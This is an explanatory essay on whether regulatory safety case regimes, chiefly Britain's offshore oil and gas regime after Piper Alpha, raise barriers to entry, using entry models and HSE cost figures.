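# Safety case compliance costs as a barrier to entry

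## Safety case regimes and the claim that they protect established firms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Under a safety case regime, a firm may legally carry on a hazardous activity only if it has made such an argument, and usually only once a regulator has accepted it. Britain regulates offshore oil and gas this way. Versions of this regime apply to nuclear plants and railways, and researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems.

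Critics of safety case regimes argue that preparing a safety case takes money and specialists whether the firm is large or small, so the requirement protects established firms from new competitors, and that those firms support it for this reason. This objection combines several claims about costs, markets and motives, some of which could be true while others are false. British offshore oil and gas is a good place to start examining them, because the regime there has operated for more than thirty years and the regulator has evaluated it more than once.

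### What a safety case contains

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the law now in force in the seas around Great Britain, makes one firm responsible for each installation. This "duty holder" is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig.

A schedule to the 2015 Regulations lists what the operator of a production platform must include in its safety case. Much of this is description of the weather and sea conditions the platform may meet, the properties of the seabed, the structure and its materials, the plant's layout, the wells and pipelines connected to it, and the maximum number of people aboard. The operator must also set out the work it plans to do, how it will control the wells and prevent fires, and where people can shelter in an emergency and how they can leave. It must describe its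 management system, which is the organisation and arrangements through which it runs the business, and the scheme under which an independent examiner checks the equipment that safety depends on.

The operator must use these descriptions to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, that it has assessed the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and that it has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that its management system is adequate to ensure that the firm and its contractors comply with the law, and that it has arranged independent audits of that system.

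For a possible gas leak near a compressor, for example, the operator has to explain how a leak could start, how often to expect one, how far a fire would spread and whom it would reach. It then has to specify which detectors, valves and walls would limit the damage and how well each must perform for people to get to shelter. If the calculation assumes that a wall resists fire for an hour, the case needs evidence that it does and a maintenance routine that keeps it in that condition. These connections make the document an argument, and much of the skilled work goes into them.

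### From preparation to revision

Work on the case begins while the platform is still being designed. The operator first sends a design notification to the regulator, which for oil and gas is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety agency, acting jointly with a government minister. The operator must send it early enough to act on any comments the regulator makes within three months. The independent examiner comments on the operator's list of safety-critical equipment, and the operator must record any reservations. The operator submits the finished safety case at least six months before production starts, or at least three months before a mobile rig moves into place. The regulator can ask for more information and for changes, and the installation may not operate until the regulator accepts the case.

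Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the duty holder must follow the procedures described in it and can be prosecuted if it does not. The duty holder must also review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results. A "material change", such as moving a platform to a new location, normally requires three months' notice and a fresh acceptance. The regulator can also order revisions. If it rejects the revisions the duty holder submits, it can suspend the case, which shuts the installation down. Dismantling a fixed platform also requires an accepted revision.

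The same basic duty has required widely varying amounts of paperwork. The first British rules, of 1992, required firms to produce a new case every three years and further cases for particular stages of an installation's life. The 2005 rules replaced these with a single case that lasts from start-up to dismantling. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimated that a platform with a typical life of 25 years would need about 16 submissions under the old rules and 6 under the new. So at least part of the burden comes from how a regulator administers the regime, and a regulator can reduce it without dropping the requirement for an accepted case.

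### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Britain adopted the offshore safety case regime after explosions and fire destroyed Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and Vielvoye (1990), reporting for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, summarised the sequence of events that Cullen thought most likely. A pump handling condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, tripped during the night shift. The crew tried to start a second pump that was down for maintenance, unaware that its pressure safety valve had been replaced with a fitting that was not leak-tight. The platform's work permit system and the handover between shifts should each have prevented this.

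Fire protection failed as well. Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were working. Even if water had reached the deluge system, which sprays large volumes over the plant, scale would have blocked many of the nozzles. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use".

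Cullen's main remedy was to make operators examine their own hazards and prove to a regulator that they had them under control. On 12 November 1990 the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the government accepted Cullen's conclusions and all 106 of his recommendations. Wakeham said that a new installation would not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case, and that operators of existing installations would submit theirs as urgently as practicable (Hansard 1990). The first regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), existing installations had until 30 November 1995 to obtain acceptance.

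Formal acceptance went further than the 1984 regulations for hazardous plants on land, which required operators only to supply information in safety reports. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, argued in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it would be inconsistent to demand that a firm demonstrate its safety and then not decide whether it had succeeded. Formal acceptance is the important step for competition because a firm that cannot produce an acceptable case cannot lawfully operate.

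### Lists and goals

Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment, design or procedure that a firm must use. Goal-based regulation sets the safety outcome and requires the firm to choose and justify the means of achieving it. Britain has used both to regulate fire protection on offshore platforms.

In 1978 the government laid regulations before Parliament that an operator could comply with by working through a list: automatic fire or gas detection and alarms, fixed extinguishing systems for special areas, portable equipment, and detailed instructions and plans. Government marine surveyors were to examine the equipment and plans before April 1980 and every two years after that, and nobody could man an installation without the examination (Hansard 1978).

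The fire regulations of 1995 require the duty holder to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016) explains what this involves. The duty holder identifies the events that could lead to a major fire, evaluates their likelihood and consequences, decides how well its protective measures must perform, and selects the measures. HSE gives deluge systems, fire-resistant coatings and blast walls as examples, but the regulation does not specify which of them a platform needs. The duty holder also sets the performance standards to suit the particular installation.

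Cullen had criticised the older rules for imposing solutions instead of objectives. He thought they had fallen behind the technology and encouraged firms to put compliance ahead of wider questions of safety. Piper Alpha, for example, had a deluge system, but its management had not made sure the system would work.

The freedom to choose methods has limits. Cullen wanted to keep detailed rules in some areas. HSE also publishes an approved code of practice, and a firm that follows its advice has done enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. A firm may use other methods, but if HSE prosecutes, the firm has to prove that they met the law. Some designs for small facilities have left out active fire protection, such as deluge systems. According to FABIG's *Provision of active fire protection on offshore installations*, HSE did not consider this good practice. A new firm in a goal-based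 regime therefore has some standard solutions to copy, which matters when judging whether goals are harder on new firms than detailed rules are.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Rules that set a goal need a test of when a firm has done enough. The British test is that risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable, a phrase that the courts defined because legislation did not. As Barrell explained it, a duty holder may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and may leave out a measure whose cost is so disproportionate to the risk that requiring it would be unreasonable. The duty holder must prove that it has done everything short of that point.

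The British test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, which requires a safety measure when it costs less than the money value of the harm it is expected to prevent. The British test requires the measure unless it costs more than some multiple of that value. The regulations do not specify the multiple, but it is well above one. For example, an operator would probably have to build a £3 million blast wall that is expected to prevent £2 million of harm, even though the wall fails the ordinary test. The operator could refuse if the same wall cost £200 million.

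Whether a safety measure is reasonable depends on the size of the risk but not on the firm's finances, so a poor entrant cannot be excused because it lacks money. A small platform with a few workers presents less risk than a large one with two hundred, so fewer expensive measures will be reasonable there. Barrell accepted, for instance, that emergency shelters needed different treatment on small or normally unmanned installations. The cost of remedial work, the changes a firm makes because its safety assessment showed they were needed, should therefore grow at least roughly with the hazard. There is less reason to expect this of the cost of writing and defending the safety case, which is the cost critics mostly have in mind.

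### The claim, link by link

The critics' objection breaks into five claims:

1. Much of the cost of a safety case is fixed, meaning that it grows little or not at all with the firm's output.
2. The expertise needed to prepare one is scarce.
3. The fixed cost and the scarce expertise weigh more on entrants than on incumbents, the firms already established in the market.
4. Fewer firms enter as a result.
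5. Incumbents know this and favour the regime because of it.

Whether the cost of safety cases is fixed depends partly on whether one counts by platform or by firm. A platform needs a safety case however much oil it produces, so the cost per barrel falls as production rises. But British law requires a case for each installation, so a firm with ten platforms will ordinarily need ten. In a survey of managers that Aberdeen University researchers carried out for HSE's 1995 evaluation, one respondent complained of having to produce separate cases even for installations of identical design. Larger firms can reuse some parts, such as the description of the management system, and the regulator may approve a joint case for several production platforms. Larger firms therefore have a cost advantage, but a smaller one than they would have if each firm needed only one case. Measuring the difference requires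 spending figures.

There is decent evidence that expertise was scarce when the regime began. In 1990 Wakeham told Parliament that his department faced stiff competition for safety specialists and had raised their pay by 23 per cent. HSE's new offshore division then sought more of them, growing from about 100 staff to 226 in the year to April 1992 and aiming for about 400. The Aberdeen researchers found that quantified risk assessment, the numerical estimate of how likely accidents are and how many people they would kill, was often the only part of the case that firms gave to outside contractors, mainly because they lacked the people or the knowledge. These were established firms that could hire the skill they lacked. An entrant with money could presumably do the same, though it would still need enough understanding of its own to run the platform as the case describes.

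The managers in the survey thought the bureaucracy was a particular problem for smaller companies, though it also affected large ones. This supports the claim that safety cases protect established firms less than it appears to, because a small company isn't necessarily a new entrant. A multinational that comes to the North Sea for the first time is an entrant with plenty of safety engineers, and a small operator with one ageing platform is an incumbent. The wait for acceptance is more likely to be a burden on newcomers specifically. An incumbent also has to wait for acceptance of a new platform, but it has income from its other platforms in the meantime, while a firm opening its first platform has no income from that market.

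A heavier compliance burden may make entry less profitable without keeping any firm out, and economists disagree about when such a cost counts as a barrier to entry. Showing that the regime reduced entry would require an estimate of how many firms would have entered without it. HSE's 2020 review reported that 72 duty holders had moved to the 2015 rules, but that figure alone cannot show whether the regime deterred firms, because the oil price, the supply of licences and the cost of a platform also affect who enters.

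The claim about motives requires different evidence, about what incumbents said and did, and why. British operators welcomed Cullen's proposals. Their trade association had itself proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. This fits the critics' account, but it fits equally well with firms that feared another Piper Alpha or preferred choosing their own fire protection to following a government list.

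This claim can also be false while the other four are true. A rule may keep competitors out even if every incumbent opposed it or never considered its effect on rivals. Incumbents may also lobby for a regime in the hope of protection that it then fails to provide. Knowing whether established firms wanted safety cases therefore does not settle whether safety cases restrict entry.

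## How a fixed compliance cost can keep a new firm out

Suppose a safety case costs a firm £10 million a year to prepare and maintain, however much oil the firm produces. A firm that produces 10 million barrels a year spends £1 a barrel on compliance, and a firm that produces 1 million barrels spends £10. A fixed cost F adds F/q to the cost of each unit when a firm makes q units, so this added cost falls as output rises. This is why the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition to deliver affordable prices* (2026) advises that when British officials cannot exempt small businesses from a rule, they should try to avoid fixed costs that disadvantage smaller and newer firms.

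A higher cost per unit doesn't necessarily keep the smaller firm out, though. If oil sells for £50 a barrel and costs either firm £30 to produce before compliance, the smaller firm still makes £10 on each barrel. It would break even at half a million barrels a year and lose money below that. Whether F excludes a firm therefore depends on how much the firm can sell and at what price, and in many markets both depend on how many competitors it has.

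### How many firms a market can hold

*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016), a survey of the theory, sets out the standard two-stage model of this problem. All the firms make the same product at the same cost. In the first stage, firms decide whether to pay the fixed cost F and enter. In the second, called Cournot competition, each firm that entered chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it.

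Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total output of all firms, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Every unit costs c to make. If a firm produces q and its rivals together produce R, its profit before paying F is

(a − b(q + R) − c) × q

The firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to this profit, which happens when a − c − bR − 2bq = 0. With n identical firms, R equals (n − 1)q, and substituting this gives

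q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

P − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

profit before F = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Each additional firm lowers the profit of all the others, because the price falls and each of them sells less. Firms keep entering until the profit only just covers F. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of firms the market can hold, rounded down to a whole number:

n = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1

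With a − c = 100 and b = 1, the results for three levels of fixed cost are as follows.

| Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms | Price minus unit cost | Total output | Profit per firm after F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 300 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Raising the fixed cost from 100 to 400 cuts the number of firms from nine to four and doubles the margin over unit cost from 10 to 20. But the four remaining firms make no more profit than the nine did. Each sells 20 units at a margin of 20, which just covers the fixed cost of 400. Customers pay for the duty through the higher price.

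The critics of safety cases have in mind something more like the middle row, where four firms each keep a profit of 100 and no fifth firm enters to compete it away. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's profit before F to about 278, less than the 300 it would have to pay. Glenn Ellison, an economist at MIT, described profits of this kind in a 2022 lecture as a "rounding error", since they exist only because a fraction of a firm cannot enter. They also mean that a higher compliance cost doesn't always reduce the number of firms. The market supports four firms at any F between 278 and 400, so a rule that raises F from 300 to 390 excludes none of them but cuts each firm's profit from 100 to 10.

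The number of firms a market can support depends as much on its size as on F. With four times as many customers, the market in the example would support nine firms even at a fixed cost of 400. The number also depends on how firms compete. If they sold identical products and undercut each other on price, a second firm would drive the price down to c and neither could recover any fixed cost, so even a small F would leave room for only one firm. A cartel keeps profits up and so, as Polo points out, leaves room for more firms.

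Nine firms aren't necessarily better than four. When the ninth firm enters, at a fixed cost of 100, it sells 10 units, but total output rises by only about 1. It takes the other 9 from its rivals, which economists call business stealing, so society pays another 100 in fixed costs for about one extra unit. The total benefit to customers and firms is 4,050 with nine firms and 4,400 with four. Free entry brings in too many firms in models like this one, although the result can reverse when firms sell different products and customers value the variety.

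That does not justify costly regulation, because the gain from having four firms comes from saving five firms' fixed costs. A rule that cuts the number to four by raising F to 400 adds more in fixed costs than it saves, and the total benefit falls to 3,200. In this example, the rule makes society better off only if the extra safety is worth more than 850.

### What counts as a barrier

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a fixed cost that all firms bear equally should be called a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the argument to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers persistently charge more than the competitive price without attracting new firms. Stigler replied in 1968 that only a cost that entrants must bear and established firms do not should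 count.

A draft of *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (McAfee, Mialon and Williams, 2003) gives Bain's two reasons for thinking that large-scale production could protect incumbents. A plant big enough to be efficient might add so much to the industry's output that the price would collapse when it opened. The plant might also cost so much that few people could raise the money, or that entrants would have to pay a higher interest rate than incumbents. Stigler did not think economies of scale were a barrier, because an entrant with access to the same technology has the same costs as an incumbent at every level of output.

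In the middle row of the table, a safety case duty that costs every firm the same is a barrier to entry by Bain's test, because four firms hold the price well above cost and make good profits, yet no other firm enters. Stigler's definition would not count it as a barrier, since a fifth firm would have to pay 300 and each of the four has also paid 300.

Stigler wrote of a cost that "is not borne" by existing firms, which leaves unclear whether past payments count. An operator whose safety case the regulator accepted ten years ago paid to prepare it then but is not paying for that now. McAfee, Mialon and Williams suggest that Stigler probably meant to include past payments, in which case a duty that applies equally to existing and new firms is not a barrier. If only present payments counted, the cost of preparing the case would be a barrier, but the cost of maintaining it would not.

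Schmalensee's *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (2004) shows why the definition of a barrier to entry matters. In one of its models, an established monopolist and its potential competitors each have to pay a sunk cost, which they cannot recover by leaving the market. Production costs nothing after that, and customers demand 1 − P units at price P. The monopolist's own sunk cost does not affect what happens next because it has already been spent. If the sunk cost is 0.12 for everyone, a single entrant would earn only 0.11 in competition with the monopolist, so it stays out and the monopolist goes on charging the full monopoly price. There is no barrier in this case by Stigler's definition. If instead the monopolist paid nothing and each entrant must pay 0.009, eight firms enter, even though there is a barrier by Stigler's definition.

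Schmalensee concludes that the entrant's own cost is the better measure for antitrust, which in the United States aims for low consumer prices. American courts have used both approaches. McAfee and Mialon describe a 1984 case in which a court treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier to competing with AT&T, and a 1986 case in which another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

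Bain's definition is enough for someone arguing that the safety case regime reduces the number of firms. To argue that the regime treats newcomers unfairly, they would have to meet Stigler's test by identifying a cost that newcomers bear and incumbents escaped.

In the published version of *What is a barrier to entry?* (2004), McAfee, Mialon and Williams classify barriers in two ways. An "economic" barrier is a cost that entrants must pay but incumbents never did, as in Stigler's definition. An "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. A "primary" barrier works alone, while an "ancillary" barrier only strengthens another barrier. They class economies of scale as an ancillary antitrust barrier.

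McAfee, Mialon and Williams make the argument for "ancillary" in *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"*. In their model, one incumbent faces one possible entrant, and customers are loyal to the incumbent, so they buy from the newcomer only at a discount. The highest price anyone would pay is 1, and the cost of production is zero. Without fixed costs, the newcomer can enter profitably as long as the discount is below 0.5. If both firms must also pay a fixed cost of 0.04, the limit drops to 0.2, so a much smaller discount is enough to keep the newcomer out.

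This probably matters little for oil, since refiners don't care whose platform a barrel came from, and more for a business whose customers have to trust the supplier. The fixed cost is also only "ancillary" if it is small. In the same model, a fixed cost above one ninth keeps the newcomer out even if customers have no loyalty. So a compliance cost that is the same for every firm can be a barrier by itself if it is large enough relative to the market, as the free-entry formula also implies.

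### How an equal duty becomes unequal

Laws are often more lenient toward existing firms than new ones. The UK government's *Competition assessment guidelines* (2023) warn that existing suppliers can often persuade officials to exempt them temporarily from a new policy, and that even this may deter entrants.

The free-entry model shows how much an exemption can be worth. If the nine firms each pay a fixed cost of 100 and demand grows until a − c is 150, each firm earns 225 before fixed costs. Normally five more firms would enter and profits would fall back to zero. But if the government introduces a safety duty costing 300 and applies it only to new firms, a tenth firm would earn about 186 and have to pay 400. It stays out, and the nine incumbents keep a profit of 125 each. If the duty applied to everyone, the nine would be losing money and three of them would have to leave. An incumbent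 that might be one of the three would therefore want the exemption and would have no reason to support the duty without it. Economists call the general tactic raising rivals' costs.

Governments have respectable reasons for exempting old plants from new rules. Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, lists the main ones: fitting new technology during construction is often cheaper in the short term than adding it later, it seems fairer not to change the rules midway, and future plants have no owners to lobby for them. But the exemption leads firms to keep old plants running longer. Stavins notes that pollution can end up higher than with no regulation, and a safety rule could similarly increase overall risk if the older plants are the more dangerous ones.

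Britain's offshore regime gave existing installations a transition period instead of a permanent exemption. This is a smaller advantage because every operator eventually needs an accepted case, and the incumbent can only delay the expense and keep producing in the meantime. The test of reasonable practicability may create a more lasting difference. Adding a blast wall to a working platform can cost far more than including it in a new design, so the operator of an old platform may be able to reject a measure that a new entrant has to adopt. The entrant would then have to pay for more safety equipment, though each item would cost less.

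Even when the same rules apply to every firm, a new entrant has to spend money before it earns any. If it spends £10 million on a safety case three years before its first sale, and pays 8 per cent a year for capital, the safety case will have cost £12.6 million by the time of that sale. The entrant has no income from other platforms to cover this in the meantime, so it has to find investors willing to wait.

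Those investors will also want to know what they can recover if the business fails. Baumol and Willig (1981) argued in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly* that sunk costs are barriers to entry but fixed costs are not. If a firm can sell its equipment for what it paid, it can enter whenever prices are high and leave when they fall, and the threat of this keeps incumbents' prices down. Most of the money spent on a safety case is sunk, because the analysis describes one installation in one place and is of little use to anyone who doesn't buy that installation. A firm can reuse its management system and what its engineers learned, but only if it stays in the business.

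Uncertainty makes a sunk cost a stronger deterrent to entry, because a firm that waits can still decide not to enter. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck (2009) measures this effect by calculating the sunk cost that would deter entry equally in a world without risk. In his simplest example, demand is equally likely to rise or fall next year. If demand is 10 this year and will be 15 or 5 from next year on, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, a firm that enters now gives up an option worth two thirds of its entry cost. A £10 million sunk cost then deters entry as much as a £16.7 million one would without risk.

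In Pindyck's full model, where demand fluctuates continually by around 20 per cent a year, the multiple is 4.63. It applies to every pound of sunk cost, so £1 million of extra work on a safety case would discourage entry in that market about as much as £4.6 million would in a market without risk. The multiple rises to 8.25 if each firm also has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year. These exact figures should not be applied to any real industry, because they depend on the assumed discount rates and the form of the demand curve. But they suggest that comparing compliance budgets will understate the deterrent. Pindyck also finds that random swings in a firm's own yearly fixed costs do not discourage entry, because the good years offset the bad. An unpredictable bill for updating a safety case should therefore matter less than an unpredictable market.

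The regulator may also refuse permission after the firm has spent its money. The safety case may be the smaller part of the loss, because an offshore operator may already have built most of the platform by the time it submits the finished case. If the platform and the case together cost £500 million and would be worthless without permission, a 2 per cent chance of refusal is an expected loss of £10 million. Outright refusal is the extreme outcome, and the early design notification should make it less likely. An incumbent runs the same kind of risk with each new platform, but it can copy from previously accepted cases and knows what the regulator tends to ask.

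A firm unsure about demand can watch the oil price for a year before it commits, but waiting does less to resolve uncertainty about whether a regulator will accept its design. The firm can find that out only by applying, or by watching another firm apply with a similar design. With a new technology, this gives every firm a reason to let another go first.

The most disputed of these disadvantages is that entrants may pay more for capital. If an untried firm had to pay 15 per cent where an incumbent paid 8, £10 million spent three years ahead would grow to £15.2 million instead of £12.6 million. Bain believed that entrants might face such a gap, and the legal scholar Richard Posner later argued that uncertainty forces them to pay a premium. Pindyck objects that Posner never explained which kind of uncertainty does this, or why it should affect entrants and not incumbents. McAfee and Mialon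 think most firms can raise large sums if entry is profitable. One possible answer to Pindyck is that lenders cannot easily judge whether a firm will satisfy a safety regulator, so they treat previously accepted safety cases as evidence. That seems plausible for a start-up, but it would need support from data on actual loans.

Sunk costs can also help an entrant. Pindyck cites work by Luis Cabral and Thomas Ross showing that a firm that cannot recover its investment has less reason to leave, so an incumbent gains less by cutting prices to drive it out. Incumbents will probably have to keep competing with a newcomer that has an accepted safety case and a finished platform.

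### Where the argument fails

The free-entry model assumes that each firm is large enough to affect the price. A North Sea oil producer generally isn't, because it sells into a world market. If half the operators left British waters, the rest would get roughly the same price for their oil. For such a producer, the fixed cost sets a minimum field size, which was half a million barrels a year in the example at the start. Smaller fields go undeveloped whether an entrant or an incumbent holds the licence. Schmalensee models a market of small firms that take the price as given, and finds that sunk costs there discourage entry and raise the price without giving incumbents any power over it. Offshore incumbents could still gain in other ways, such as facing fewer rival bids for licences or charging more to hire out drilling rigs.

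The argument is also weak when the safety case costs little compared with the plant. F in the formula is the whole fixed cost of being in the market, and n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F. If a safety case adds 1 per cent to the fixed cost of a platform, n + 1 falls by about half of 1 per cent. That usually excludes nobody, though it occasionally keeps out a firm that would only just have entered. The same safety case could keep out a business with cheap equipment, for which it might be the largest single cost of starting up.

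Only spending that the firm would not otherwise have made counts as a compliance cost. A careful operator would study its fire risks even without a legal duty, and its insurers and lenders might insist on it. If £7 million of a £10 million safety case pays for work the firm would have done anyway, the regime adds £3 million to F.

The argument also has little bearing on entrants that are subsidiaries of large companies. A subsidiary can borrow at its parent's rate and adopt its parent's management system, and the parent can absorb the loss if the regulator refuses permission. The remaining cost is that of the safety case for the new installation, which an incumbent would also have to pay.

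A small firm can sometimes share the cost by hiring equipment. The owner of a mobile drilling rig is its duty holder, so an oil company that needs a rig for three months doesn't have to prepare the rig's safety case. The company pays a share of the cost in the hire charge, and the owner recovers the rest from other customers. For the oil company, this turns most of the fixed cost into one that varies with use.

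## What safety cases have cost in the North Sea, and which costs are fixed

A fixed cost keeps firms out only if it is large enough, and HSE has tried to measure the size of this cost for offshore safety cases. Its 1995 evaluation estimated the cost of the first round of cases, and a 2020 review estimated the cost of moving to the 2015 rules. In both, most of the money went on costs that recur with each new platform. The costs that a firm pays only once were small, at least among the firms that answered.

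### What firms spent from 1992 to 1995

The Aberdeen University researchers obtained the 1995 figures by surveying 16 oil and gas companies and 5 drilling companies. The companies varied in size, ownership and North Sea experience. HSE did not choose them and received anonymised results. Each company had several weeks to look up its spending, and a senior finance or safety manager then discussed it with the researchers in person. All 16 oil and gas companies and 3 of the drilling companies supplied usable cost data.

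The researchers asked only for spending beyond a firm's normal operations, which is the right measure here, but many respondents found this hard to separate from other spending. They had started some safety work on their own initiative after Piper Alpha, and other new rules required some too. For example, the 19 firms spent £465 million between 1988 and 1992 on emergency shutdown valves, which separate regulations made compulsory in 1989.

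The firms reported spending £971 million from 1992 to 1995 in response to Cullen's recommendations and the safety case regulations. Some of the 1995 spending was forecast, because the survey took place early that year.

| Spending by 19 firms, 1992 to 1995 | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases for existing installations | 102.1 | 11% |
| Preparing safety cases for new installations | 26.3 | 3% |
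| Revisions, modifications and abandonment cases | 6.0 | 1% |
| *All safety case preparation* | *134.5* | *14%* |
| Remedial work | 779.6 | 80% |
| Extra internal management | 56.7 | 6% |
| Other | 0.3 | 0% |
| Total | 971.0 | 100% |

The safety case documents accounted for about a seventh of the spending. Most of the rest went into steel and equipment. The firms spent £201.7 million on temporary refuges, the protected areas where a crew can shelter from a fire, £120.5 million on moving living quarters or building separate ones, and £69.7 million on gas detection.

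The researchers then used averages for firms of similar size to estimate spending by the companies they had not surveyed. They estimated that the safety case regulations cost the whole industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion in 1995 prices. HSE's economists had forecast between £1.23 billion and £2.05 billion for the same period, so the estimated cost was near the low end of the forecast.

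The 20 per cent combined share for preparation and internal management is probably too low, because only six of the oil companies counted the time of their managers and senior executives. The researchers thought the missing time might be worth about £100 million. Adding all of that to the 19 firms' total would raise the share to 27 per cent, and remedial work would still account for nearly three quarters.

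Most of the £1.3 billion paid for safety improvements that the safety cases led to, which matters for the critics' argument because the whole sum is easy to quote as the cost of the cases themselves. This remedial work is also a fixed cost in the narrow sense, since a refuge doesn't get cheaper when a platform's output falls. But its cost grows with crew size and the number of platforms, which limits the advantage of being a large operator.

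### The price of one case

The survey's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per safety case, which it didn't report. If the firms outside the survey spent the same share of their overall spending on preparation as the surveyed firms did, the industry paid between £115 million and £131 million for the cases covering existing installations. HSE received 216 of these by the November 1993 deadline, which works out at between £530,000 and £610,000 each, in the money of the time.

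If a safety case costs £570,000 and the operator spreads this over a platform's 25-year life at 8 per cent interest, it comes to about £53,000 a year. That is 5p a barrel on a platform producing a million barrels a year and 53p on one producing 100,000. The hypothetical £10 million a year at the start of the previous section illustrates the mechanism but is far more than it costs to write a typical North Sea case. Even on the smaller platform, 53p a barrel would decide whether the platform was worth running only if margins were very thin.

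A safety case for a new platform may have cost more than the £570,000 average. The 19 firms spent or expected to spend £26.3 million on design safety cases, and HSE had received only 13 from the entire industry by the end of March 1995. The two figures cover different firms and slightly different dates, and some of the money presumably went on cases not yet submitted, so dividing one by the other would give a misleading average. Still, they suggest that an entrant building its own platform should not count on paying only £570,000.

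Firms also had to defend their cases. When HSE's assessors had a serious concern, they sent the duty holder a formal note, and by March 1995 they had sent 588 notes that would or might prevent acceptance. In a small sample that HSE analysed, about 10 per cent of notes led to a tangible safety improvement. Duty holders settled the rest by clarifying the argument or supplying more information. An incumbent's experience probably helps most in this part of the process.

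### Old platforms and new ones

The first round treated existing and new platforms differently, in two ways that worked against each other.

The transition period, which ended on 30 November 1995, was a substantial concession to existing platforms. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases, so more than half of the existing installations were operating without acceptance eight months before the deadline. HSE had planned to finish 118 assessments by then but had finished 92. It had made existing installations its top priority, so a newcomer with a finished platform might have had to wait while assessors worked on its competitors' cases.

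The operators of old platforms faced most of the remedial work. HSE looked at 13 installations whose safety cases gave risk figures before and after the planned improvements, and three first-generation platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the total reduction in risk. That figure measures risk rather than spending, but it fits the survey, in which moving accommodation and building refuges were among the largest expenses. The designer of a new platform can put the living quarters in a safe place from the start.

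The 30 months between the start of the regulations and the deadline let incumbents save interest by delaying remedial work. At 8 per cent interest, putting off all of it until the deadline would have saved roughly 17.5 per cent of the cost, or £136 million of the £780 million that the 19 firms spent. The actual saving was smaller, because they spent £200 million on this work in 1993 alone. Even with the full saving, incumbents would have paid less than firms building new platforms only if building in the same protection cost more than about 82 per cent as much as adding it to an old platform. That seems unlikely for work such as relocating an accommodation block.

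This leaves out two advantages for the incumbent. One is the income from two and a half years of uninterrupted production, which was surely worth more than the interest. The other is the test of reasonable practicability, which may have excused old platforms from some measures. Still, the owners of the oldest platforms seem to have paid heavily to stay in business, which one wouldn't expect if the regime spared established firms.

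The regime has removed existing capacity at least once. The owner of a semi-submersible drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. It withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. Competitors may have benefited, but the rig left because of its condition, not because of the cost of preparing a safety case.

### Fewer submissions after 2005

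What a firm spends on safety cases also depends on how often it has to write one. The 2005 reform cut the number of submissions over a production platform's typical life from 16 to 6, according to HSE's breakdown.

| Type of submission | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Material change | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operations | 3 | 0 |
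| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

The numbers of material changes and combined operations are assumptions. In a combined operation, two installations work together, such as a drilling rig and a platform. The operator still has to notify HSE about combined operations but no longer needs a safety case for them. The table doesn't count the five-yearly reviews.

Of the ten submissions the reform removed, only the design case was due before the platform started producing. The other nine were due later, when the platform had an income, and a firm deciding whether to enter gives later costs less weight. At 8 per cent interest, a £100,000 update due 12 years after the decision is worth only about £40,000 at the time of the decision. The reform therefore reduced the cost of staying in the North Sea more than the cost of entering. It also saved an incumbent and an entrant about the same amount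 per platform.

The early design notification, which replaced the design case, may have helped newcomers more. HSE believes that raising problems at that stage makes the operator's safety case more likely to succeed the first time, and early advice should be most useful to a firm with no accepted cases to copy.

### The switch to the 2015 rules

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union required safety cases for offshore oil and gas throughout its waters, using the British system as its main model. Britain still had to add some requirements to match, mostly about the environment and company-wide policy. It did so in the 2015 rules, and every existing installation had to move to them by the summer of 2018.

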